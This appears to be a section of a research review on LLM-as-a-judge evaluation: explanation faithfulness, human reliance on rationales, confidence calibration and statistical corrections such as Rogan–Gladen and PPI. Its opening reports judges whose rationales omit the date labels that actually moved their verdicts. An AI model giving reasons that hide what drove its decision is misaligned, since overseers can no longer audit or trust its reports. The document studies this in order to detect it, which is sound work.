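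An answer's date can be relevant, since a scientific explanation from 1950 could be outdated. But if a judge marks an answer down because of its date, the rationale should mention this, or the reader can't tell whether the reason is a good one.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, a 2026 follow-up with six judges, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues found that two did often mention the dates on ELI5. Gemma-3-27B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points, respectively. On creative writing, the mentions fell to 0% and 5%, while the shifts remained about 30 points.

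Judges also mentioned labels that had little effect. Qwen3-235B referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, but swapping those labels moved its overall choices by only 3 points, though shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Readers therefore can't assume that the reasons a judge gives caused its verdict, and auditors who search rationales for signs of bias will miss much of it.

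### Trust, reliance and warranted reliance

Trust is an attitude, usually defined as a willingness to rely on something, while reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a verdict without checking it. Reliance is warranted when the verdict is right, so a rationale that encourages warranted reliance should lead people to accept more right verdicts, reject more wrong ones, or both. Someone who accepts every verdict from a judge that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time but will never catch an error.

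Most research on how people react to explanations covers explanations of a model's answers, not of a judge's verdicts. But a verdict is itself an answer to the question "Is this correct?", so a fluent rationale could make a wrong verdict more convincing, as it does with a wrong answer.

Other differences between these experiments and checking a judge in practice make the size of the effect hard to predict. The checker can see the answer being evaluated, which may contain its own argument against the verdict. Developers who audit judges may know the subject better than the paid volunteers did, but they may also read hundreds of verdicts in a row and give each one less attention.

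### Explaining a verdict or its uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026; reprinted in Sun's thesis) is the closest study to the judge's situation. It concerns fact-checking, where the model's output is already a verdict of true or false. The researchers showed 208 people eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B and a percentage for the model's certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

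All three groups saw the verdict and the percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. The third group read no explanation. Everyone could click to open the two evidence documents, then chose either to use the verdict or to "do more research".

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
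|---|---|---|---|
| Used a correct verdict | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used a wrong verdict | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Difference | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |
| People who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The explanations made no statistically significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. People who read about the model's uncertainty used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest correct ones, which looks more like general caution than better judgement. Some found these explanations contradictory or confusing.

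Explanations reduced checking. People without one were much more likely to open both documents, yet they were no better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. The explanations quoted or summarized the evidence, so they may have given readers enough to judge the verdict without opening both. This result may not apply to a judge whose rationale cites nothing the reader can inspect.

The certainty percentage had a clearer effect. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The study varied certainty independently of correctness, so a high percentage did not make a verdict more likely to be right.

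The study also measured trust with a questionnaire, but the results are hard to interpret. Across all participants, those who reported more trust used the model's verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425). But the paper also reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. Since the groups did not differ noticeably in average trust, the two results can't easily both be right, and one may have the wrong sign.

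### False trust in exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check an answer themselves. In this May 2026 experiment, high school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, four of which it had answered wrongly. They earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw one of the following:

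- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning;
- the answer with a summary of that reasoning;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation of why it was correct;
- the answer with arguments for and against it.

According to the paper's summary, reasoning and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and only the two-sided arguments helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The paper's results don't support such a sharp contrast. In the table, the difference is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

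| Shown with the answer | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | Difference | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |

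The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures for correct answers, 60.9% and 75.0%.) The explanation therefore persuaded people, but it also seems to have given them some information about which answers were correct. Full reasoning helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided arguments did, and it barely changed how many wrong answers they accepted. By contrast, the LLM judges that Cai and colleagues tested became more lenient but hardly any better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

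Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

> false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, false trust in the group that saw no explanation is 54.2/(54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. That is the highest of the five groups, so by the paper's own definition every kind of explanation lowered false trust. The researchers attribute the high baseline to people's limited knowledge of the subjects, which is reasonable but doesn't support their claim that explanations increased false trust over the baseline.

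The sample was too small to rank the explanations. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 7 percentage points. Neither the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% nor the fall to 46.9% is clearly more than chance. Acceptance of correct answers rose by about two standard errors with one-sided explanations, but that overstates the evidence because each person made several judgements.

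Explanations seemed to help only people who didn't already know the answer. Among those who said they might solve a problem given more time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone, 64.0% with two-sided arguments and 61.7% with full reasoning. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, accuracy rose less, from 46.7% with the answer alone to 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 58.9% with full reasoning. Among those who said they knew the answer, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone but 61.5% with two-sided arguments. These groups are smaller still, but the results suggest that more argument may not always help an expert.

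People were also bad at telling where an explanation came from. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could describe R1's process only by coincidence. Yet people rated them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

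*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 308 people. It used hard two-choice questions, including yes-or-no questions such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. The researchers had prepared these answers using 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same final answer as Theta.

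| Theta's response | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both. The rise for wrong answers was only 4.6 points, which alone could be chance, but it is consistent with a long line of research in which explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's mistakes.

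Sources were more useful, raising agreement with correct answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Adding an explanation to the sources brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%, close to its level with neither.

The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they already were. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, and fabricated or irrelevant links could easily make matters worse.

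Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave its population as 213 million out of South America's 430 million, which is just under half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Contradictions therefore seem to help people notice errors, although the researchers didn't assign them at random and the three questions may have differed in other ways.

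Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Many took its explanations as fairly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when the explanations included sources or step-by-step working. Someone who reads a judge's rationale that way could mistake a list of good qualities for the cause of the verdict, as with the date labels above.

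### Balanced verifiability

A high rate of correct judgements doesn't necessarily mean that a justification helped. The answers may have been easy to check, or the model may have been right so often that accepting every answer worked. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a measure that is meant to account for both possibilities.

Their measure, balanced verifiability, sorts answers into four groups by whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. It then averages, across the four groups, the share of answers that a rater judges correctly with the justification. In this invented example, a model gives 80 correct and 20 wrong answers.

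| Answer | Judgement without the justification | Number | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted (right) | 60 | 57 (0.95) |
| Correct | Rejected (mistaken) | 20 | 16 (0.80) |
| Wrong | Rejected (right) | 10 | 6 (0.60) |
| Wrong | Accepted (mistaken) | 10 | 1 (0.10) |

> balanced verifiability = (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.10)/4 ≈ 0.61

The justifications raised the rater's overall accuracy from 70% to 80%. The rater accepted 73 of the 80 correct answers, up from 60, but rejected only 7 of the 20 wrong ones, down from 10. This loss doesn't show in overall accuracy because most answers are correct. Balanced verifiability gives the 20 wrong answers as much weight as the 80 correct ones.

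A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, because two of the shares are 1 and the other two are 0. A rater who ignores the justifications and repeats every earlier judgement also scores 0.5, no matter how accurate those judgements were. The measure is therefore not an accuracy rate, and its value depends on who supplies the baseline judgements.

The researchers tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with justifications and eight without. The students' accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. With 152 judgements of each kind, the difference is about four judgements, far too small to show that justifications did harm. The result does suggest that the justifications gave these students little they couldn't work out alone.

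LLM raters that had to answer immediately improved much more with a justification, from 0.550 to 0.848. They did poorly without one, so they had more room to improve. This fits the exam study, where explanations raised accuracy only among people who didn't already know the answer.

Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models on five benchmarks, using three small commercial models as raters instead of people. More accurate models did not write justifications that were easier to check, and the most accurate ones tended to have the lowest balanced verifiability. Most of the decline came from wrong answers. The same thing happened during the training of Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. Among wrong answers that raters accepted without a justification, the share they caught when given one fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after a preference-based training stage.

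The researchers suggest that preference training makes every justification more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Another possible cause is that a stronger model mostly fails on harder problems, where errors are harder to find whatever the explanation. Sorting answers by the baseline judgement only partly controls for difficulty. Either way, a more capable judge won't necessarily write rationales that make its remaining mistakes easier to spot.

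Changing the style of the justifications had inconsistent effects, and adding hedges to the model's least confident ones usually raised balanced verifiability by less than 0.02. New information helped more. Pointing out where a mathematical solution disagreed with the model's other attempts raised the score by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim raised it by 0.026 to 0.086. These gains were measured with LLM raters, so people may benefit less.

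### Which output invites more checking

None of these studies compared a verdict alone, a graded score and a verdict with stated uncertainty for the same judgements. The fact-checking study comes closest, but even the group that got no explanations saw a certainty percentage, and no group saw a graded score.

The available evidence suggests that people want to check an answer more when it comes without an explanation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they were likely to ask a follow-up question in 71.4% of cases when a correct answer had no explanation, but in only 28.2% when it had one. The figures for wrong answers were similar, at 65.3% and 27.6%. However, participants couldn't actually ask anything, and with no sources to consult they still agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers that had no explanation.

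Whether people check evidence seems to depend more on having it on the same screen than on the wording of the output. Nearly two thirds of the people in the fact-checking study opened every document, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never followed a link. But the tasks differed in other ways, including how serious a mistake may have seemed. The fact-checking group that opened the most evidence did not use fewer wrong verdicts than the other groups, so researchers can't count clicks instead of measuring errors.

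A low certainty percentage made people less willing to use a verdict. But whether certainty was high or low, they reported relying on the evidence more than on anything else. The percentage may therefore affect whether people accept a verdict more than how much they check it, which is useful only if the percentage is accurate.

How people react to a judge's graded scores is an open question. A reader might check a 3 out of 5 because it indicates a fault without identifying it, or might accept it as a careful compromise. Researchers could test this by giving different groups the same judgements as bare verdicts, as scores, or as verdicts with a stated uncertainty, each with and without a rationale. Half of the judgements should be wrong, and every group should have access to the same evidence. The researchers would need to measure how many right and wrong judgements people accepted and how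 often they opened the evidence.

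## Calibration of verdicts, scores and averages

A verdict's certainty percentage helps readers only if it matches how often the judge is right. This match is called calibration, and what has to match depends on the format of the judge's output.

| Output | What calibration requires |
|---|---|
| A verdict with 80% confidence | 80% of such verdicts are right |
| A score of 4 out of 5 | Answers with this score have a known average human rating |
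| A 70% preference for answer A | 70% of people prefer A |

Readers can interpret a judge's score even when it differs from the average human rating, as long as they know that average. For example, if people give an average of 3.4 to the answers that a judge scores 4, readers can treat the judge's 4 as a 3.4.

A quality score reflects criteria such as completeness as well as correctness, so a score of 8 out of 10 does not mean that an answer has an 80% chance of being true. Human labels might show that 80% of the answers a judge scored 8 on a benchmark are correct, but that figure would describe only that judge on that benchmark. On the same benchmark, 75% of the answers the judge scored 6 might be correct, rather than 60%.

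A judge's 70% preference for answer A may be the probability that A is the better answer, or the predicted share of people who prefer A. If there is strong evidence that people split 70 to 30 in favor of A, the probability that the majority prefers A should be close to 100%, even though the predicted share is 70%. A 50% preference is also ambiguous, because people may be evenly divided or the judge may have no evidence of what they prefer.

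*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested whether a judge can predict how people's labels will split. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had labelled whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the share of people choosing each label. Lail measured its error by adding up the differences between predicted and actual shares, so a prediction of 60, 30 and 10% for an actual split of 40, 40 and 20% has an error of 0.4. By the same measure, two random halves of the 100 people differed by 0.158 on average. The judge's error was about three times as large, although its average stated confidence was above 90 out of 100.

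More human labels can reduce the part of a judge's uncertainty that comes from too little information, but not the part that comes from real disagreement between people. Lail therefore estimated the two kinds of uncertainty separately when choosing which items to send for labelling. Choosing by the estimate of the first kind removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed almost as much error (14.3 units).

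### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts. Its confidence is 0.9 in five of them, of which four are right, and 0.6 in the other five, of which two are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups verdicts with similar confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each group by its size:

> ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|
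>
> = 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15

The Brier score compares the confidence c in each verdict with the result z, which is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

> Brier score = Σ (c − z)² / N
>
> = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both. The table shows the effect of replacing the judge's confidence values. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

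| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every verdict | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

If a judge is right six times out of ten, giving every verdict a confidence of 0.6 removes the calibration error but makes confidence useless for finding mistakes, because right and wrong verdicts get the same value. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to report AUROC along with ECE. The Brier score gets worse in this example, but it combines calibration and discriminability in one number, so it can't show which changed.

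The problem also occurs in practice. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence in its own answers, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

ECE also depends on the choice of groups. If a group contains some verdicts with too much confidence and others with too little, the errors can cancel out.

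*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested how confident 15 leading models were in their own answers to 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence.

### Confidence on JudgeBench

A judge's confidence can come from four sources:

- token probability, which the model assigns to the label it returns;
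- stated confidence, a number the model writes when asked;
- repeated sampling, where confidence is the share of runs that return the same label;
- internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing the prompt.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared all but the last of these. It tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench's pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The table gives stated-confidence results for six of the models. Accuracy and ECE are percentages, and the last column is their sum.

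| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 12.1 | 88.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 | 89.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 | 94.5 |

If a judge is overconfident in every group of verdicts, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its ECE and accuracy gives its average confidence. For nine of the 14 judges, this sum is between 85 and 91, so they seem to have stated about the same average confidence however often they were right. Ranking these judges by ECE is therefore almost the same as ranking them by accuracy.

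The other two sources were no better for GPT-4o, with an ECE of 47.1 for ten repeated samples and 45.1 for token probabilities.

The scoring rule may exaggerate the overconfidence. Accuracies as low as 20% on a choice between two answers suggest that the study used JudgeBench's usual two-order rule, under which guessing scores only 25%. A judge that guessed and stated 50% confidence would have an ECE of 25 under that rule, so part of the measured error could be slot bias. The error is still a reason not to rely on the confidence a judge states after seeing the answers in only one order.

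### Token probabilities close to 1

Qi, Dantsev and Sun found in *VERDI* (May 2026) that token probabilities can be nearly constant. GPT-4.1-mini checked claims against source documents and returned its analysis, then its verdict, in JSON. On two of the three public datasets, SummEval and FEVER, between 99.4 and 100% of the probabilities were above 0.999. The likely cause is that the model wrote its analysis first, since a rationale concentrates probability on one label. The AUROC for using these probabilities to identify correct verdicts was between 0.37 and 0.52 on the three datasets.

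Three open Qwen3.5 models had a different problem, assigning higher average probabilities to their wrong verdicts than to their right ones in four of six combinations of model and dataset. AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.49, so choosing the verdicts with the highest probabilities would have been worse than choosing at random.

As of March 2026, Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI hid them when its models used reasoning.

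VERDI estimates confidence from the judge's written analysis. The judge lists the claims in a text, checks each one and then gives a verdict. Software measures how many steps agree with the verdict, how evenly the claims divide, and how much of the quoted evidence appears in the source. It also records features such as length and the number of hedging words. A statistical model fitted to labelled verdicts combines these measures into a probability that the verdict is right.

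VERDI's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.66 to 0.80 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.56 to 0.70 for the Qwen models. The comparison is a little unfair to token probabilities, because VERDI learned from labels and the token probabilities were used as they were. With labels, a signal whose AUROC is below 0.5 could be reversed to make it useful. For Qwen3.5-27B on SummEval, reversing the token probabilities would raise their AUROC from 0.325 to 0.675, above VERDI's 0.637.

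VERDI did better on a set of checks of AI-written text about job seekers. On three of them, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, sending 18 to 23% of verdicts to a person would have caught 71 to 88% of the errors. But VERDI can't find errors that follow consistently from a misreading of the evidence. In 59% of GPT-4.1-mini's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the reasoning steps agreed with the verdict.

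### Confidence from internal activations

A linear probe predicts something from a weighted sum of a model's activations. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right by minimizing the Brier score. They drew the labelled pairs from a collection of about 23,000 and then tested the probes on two other benchmarks. The table gives ECE as a percentage for two open judges.

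| Benchmark and judge | Stated confidence | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, Llama 70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 7.7 |
| JudgeBench, Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 19.8 | 5.9 |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 2.7 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

The probes did best on JudgeBench and worst on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right so often on RewardBench that their usual high confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probes' confidence is too low. The same judge, stating confidence in the same way, can therefore look well calibrated on one benchmark and badly calibrated on another.

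A probe needs only one run of the judge, so it takes about a tenth of the compute of ten samples. But it needs access to the judge's activations, which rules out most commercial models. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled verdicts and the other methods were not, so some of the probes' advantage on JudgeBench may come from the labels.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) applied probes to graded scores. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5-27B rated SummEval's 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break activations down into separate features and kept the few dozen that best distinguished summaries with high expert ratings from those with low ones. They fitted probes to the expert ratings of 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320.

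The table compares agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma probe | Qwen's score | Qwen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probes agreed better with the experts in seven of eight cases, although the two differences for relevance were small and could be due to chance. The gap was by far the largest for fluency. The prompt told the judges to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may have marked down text that the experts considered fluent. This would be mainly a calibration error. The experts rated most summaries highly for fluency, and α can fall below zero when a judge's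 scores are all too low, even if their order is reasonable.

Labels could correct such an error without access to activations. Haldar and colleagues checked this by fitting a probe to the judge's output, which improved agreement, but less than using the activations did. They also rounded the score's probability-weighted average to a whole number, which lost some information. Their result shows that expert ratings can be predicted from the activations, but it doesn't show that the judge uses that information when it gives a score.

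### Recalibration on a new task

If a judge's confidence is consistently too high, a simple formula can lower it. Temperature scaling raises the odds of being right to the power 1/T, where T is fitted to labelled examples. A confidence of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which T = 2 reduces to 3 to 1, a confidence of 0.75. Platt scaling can also shift confidence up or down. If the fitted formula is increasing, neither method changes the order of the verdicts, so AUROC stays the same.

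A correction formula fitted on one task may not work on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (September 2026) with 13 judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, summaries and code. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. The eight main judges, all small open models, had an average Brier score of 0.414 before any correction, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

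Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 34% of the tests, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. The two methods differed in formula as well as in labels, but the results support collecting a few labels from the task at hand. The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor guide to whether a formula would transfer (the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero).

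### Correcting an average of verdicts

Often an evaluator only needs an average, such as a model's accuracy on a benchmark, which calibrated probabilities would provide directly. If a calibrated judge gives each of 100 answers an 80% chance of being correct, the average of 80% is about the true accuracy. But if the judge has to return verdicts, it may mark all 100 as correct, giving an accuracy of 100%.

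The bias in a share of YES verdicts depends on the judge's sensitivity, q₁, and its specificity, q₀. If θ is the true accuracy, the judge accepts a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones. The observed pass rate p is therefore:

> p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)
>
> = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

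> θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. Two models with true accuracies of 50% and 80% would have these pass rates:

> 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.625
>
> 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to 19.5 because every gap is multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.65 here. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. Applying the correction to 0.625 gives (0.625 − 0.30)/0.65, or 50%, the correct value.

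The raw pass rate is too high for both models because this judge accepts many wrong answers. If a model's true accuracy were above 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, the judge's wrong rejections would outnumber its wrong acceptances and the pass rate would be too low.

A strict judge can have a much larger bias. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 292 attempts to combine conflicting code edits. It accepted none of the attempts that people considered bad, but only 64.6% of those they considered good. A tool that succeeded 80% of the time would get a pass rate of about 52% from this judge.

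Two judges can also agree with people about equally often and still give different averages. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, the judges DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with a human's verdicts 91.4% and 90.0% of the time. When they disagreed with the human, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. Replacing DeepSeek with Claude raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points but did not change the direction of the study's significant comparisons.

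### The cost in human labels

The correction needs human labels to estimate q₁ and q₀, and errors in those estimates carry over to the result. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately:

> [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of answers with only a judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers with human labels. For the judge above, with 100 labelled answers of each kind, a true accuracy of 50% and unlimited verdicts, the 95% interval extends about 7.7 points on either side of the estimate. Ignoring the judge and having people label a random sample of 200 of the model's answers would give a narrower interval, about 6.9 points on either side.

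*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges, including strong ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, on predicting which chatbot answers people chose. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to help at all.

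*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an evaluator who labels answers directly can use confidence to choose which ones to check, but must correct for this choice when calculating accuracy. Suppose 5% of 900 high-confidence answers and 40% of 100 low-confidence answers are wrong. Someone who checks 50 from each group will find errors in about 22.5% of the sample. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all the answers gives the true rate, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

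### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction works for verdicts, but graded scores have no single sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) works for both. It takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores in a labelled sample:

> corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

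Suppose a judge's scores average 4.2 on 5,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers, the judge's scores average 4.1 and human scores average 3.6. The human average is 0.5 lower, so the corrected average for the 5,000 is 4.2 − 0.5 = 3.7. The human scores alone would give 3.6, but the judge's lower average on the sample suggests that those answers were slightly worse than the rest, and the correction allows for this.

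A poor judge's scores may not be good evidence that the sample was worse. A refined version, PPI++, therefore multiplies that 0.1 difference by a weight λ:

> corrected average = 3.6 + λ × (4.2 − 4.1)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The software chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight close to zero.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when the labelled answers are a random sample, PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for verdicts, and PPI++ has a lower variance still. For graded scores, the paper also recommends estimating the average human rating separately for each judge score, so that a 4 might be read as a 3.4. This helps when equal steps in the judge's scores correspond to unequal steps in human ratings.

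A January 2026 test of the methods used three sets of human choices between Claude Opus 4 and another model, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Human labels were available for 10% of each set. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

Even the best of these helps little. Each 10% sample contained only 41 to 49 labels, and the standard formula for a percentage gives an interval 24 to 26 points wide from the labels alone. The methods treat small samples a little differently, but the judges, whose values of J were only 0.14 to 0.46, clearly added very little.

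### When the corrections fail

PPI can fail when the labelled sample has a different mix of answers than the new test. If 80% of the labelled answers are correct, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 passes 82% of them, so PPI subtracts 2 points from the judge's pass rate on the new test. If the true accuracy on that test is 50%, the judge passes 62.5% and PPI returns 60.5%. Rogan–Gladen would return 50%, because its correction uses only the judge's error rates, which have not changed.

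Those error rates may change when the judge evaluates a different model. In Tu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught far fewer wrong answers when they came with DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning than with Qwen3-8B's.

Suppose models X and Y are both right 70% of the time, but Y's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's specificity is 0.70 for X and 0.50 for Y. If its sensitivity is 0.95 for both, their pass rates are 75.5% and 81.5%. If the evaluator measures the judge's error rates only on X and uses them to correct both pass rates, the corrected accuracies are 70% and 79.2%. Y's false lead grows from 6 points to more than 9 because the correction divides it by 0.65, which is X's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

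*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found a more extreme case in a comparison of Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. The table gives estimates of Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
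| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen. Correcting them with the same error rates for both models made the mistake worse. The 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so the wrong conclusion looked certain. The shared rates were a poor fit because the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. With separate error rates, the interval no longer ruled out a lead for Gemma, but J for Gemma's answers was so close to zero that the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 just missed the true value.

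The paper recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting an interval for the difference. In biology, this check would have clearly revealed the problem. In mathematics, the interval included zero, but the correction with shared error rates still showed a significant lead for Qwen when the models were almost equal. Checking J also requires labelled answers from every model, so sharing error rates then saves much less labelling.

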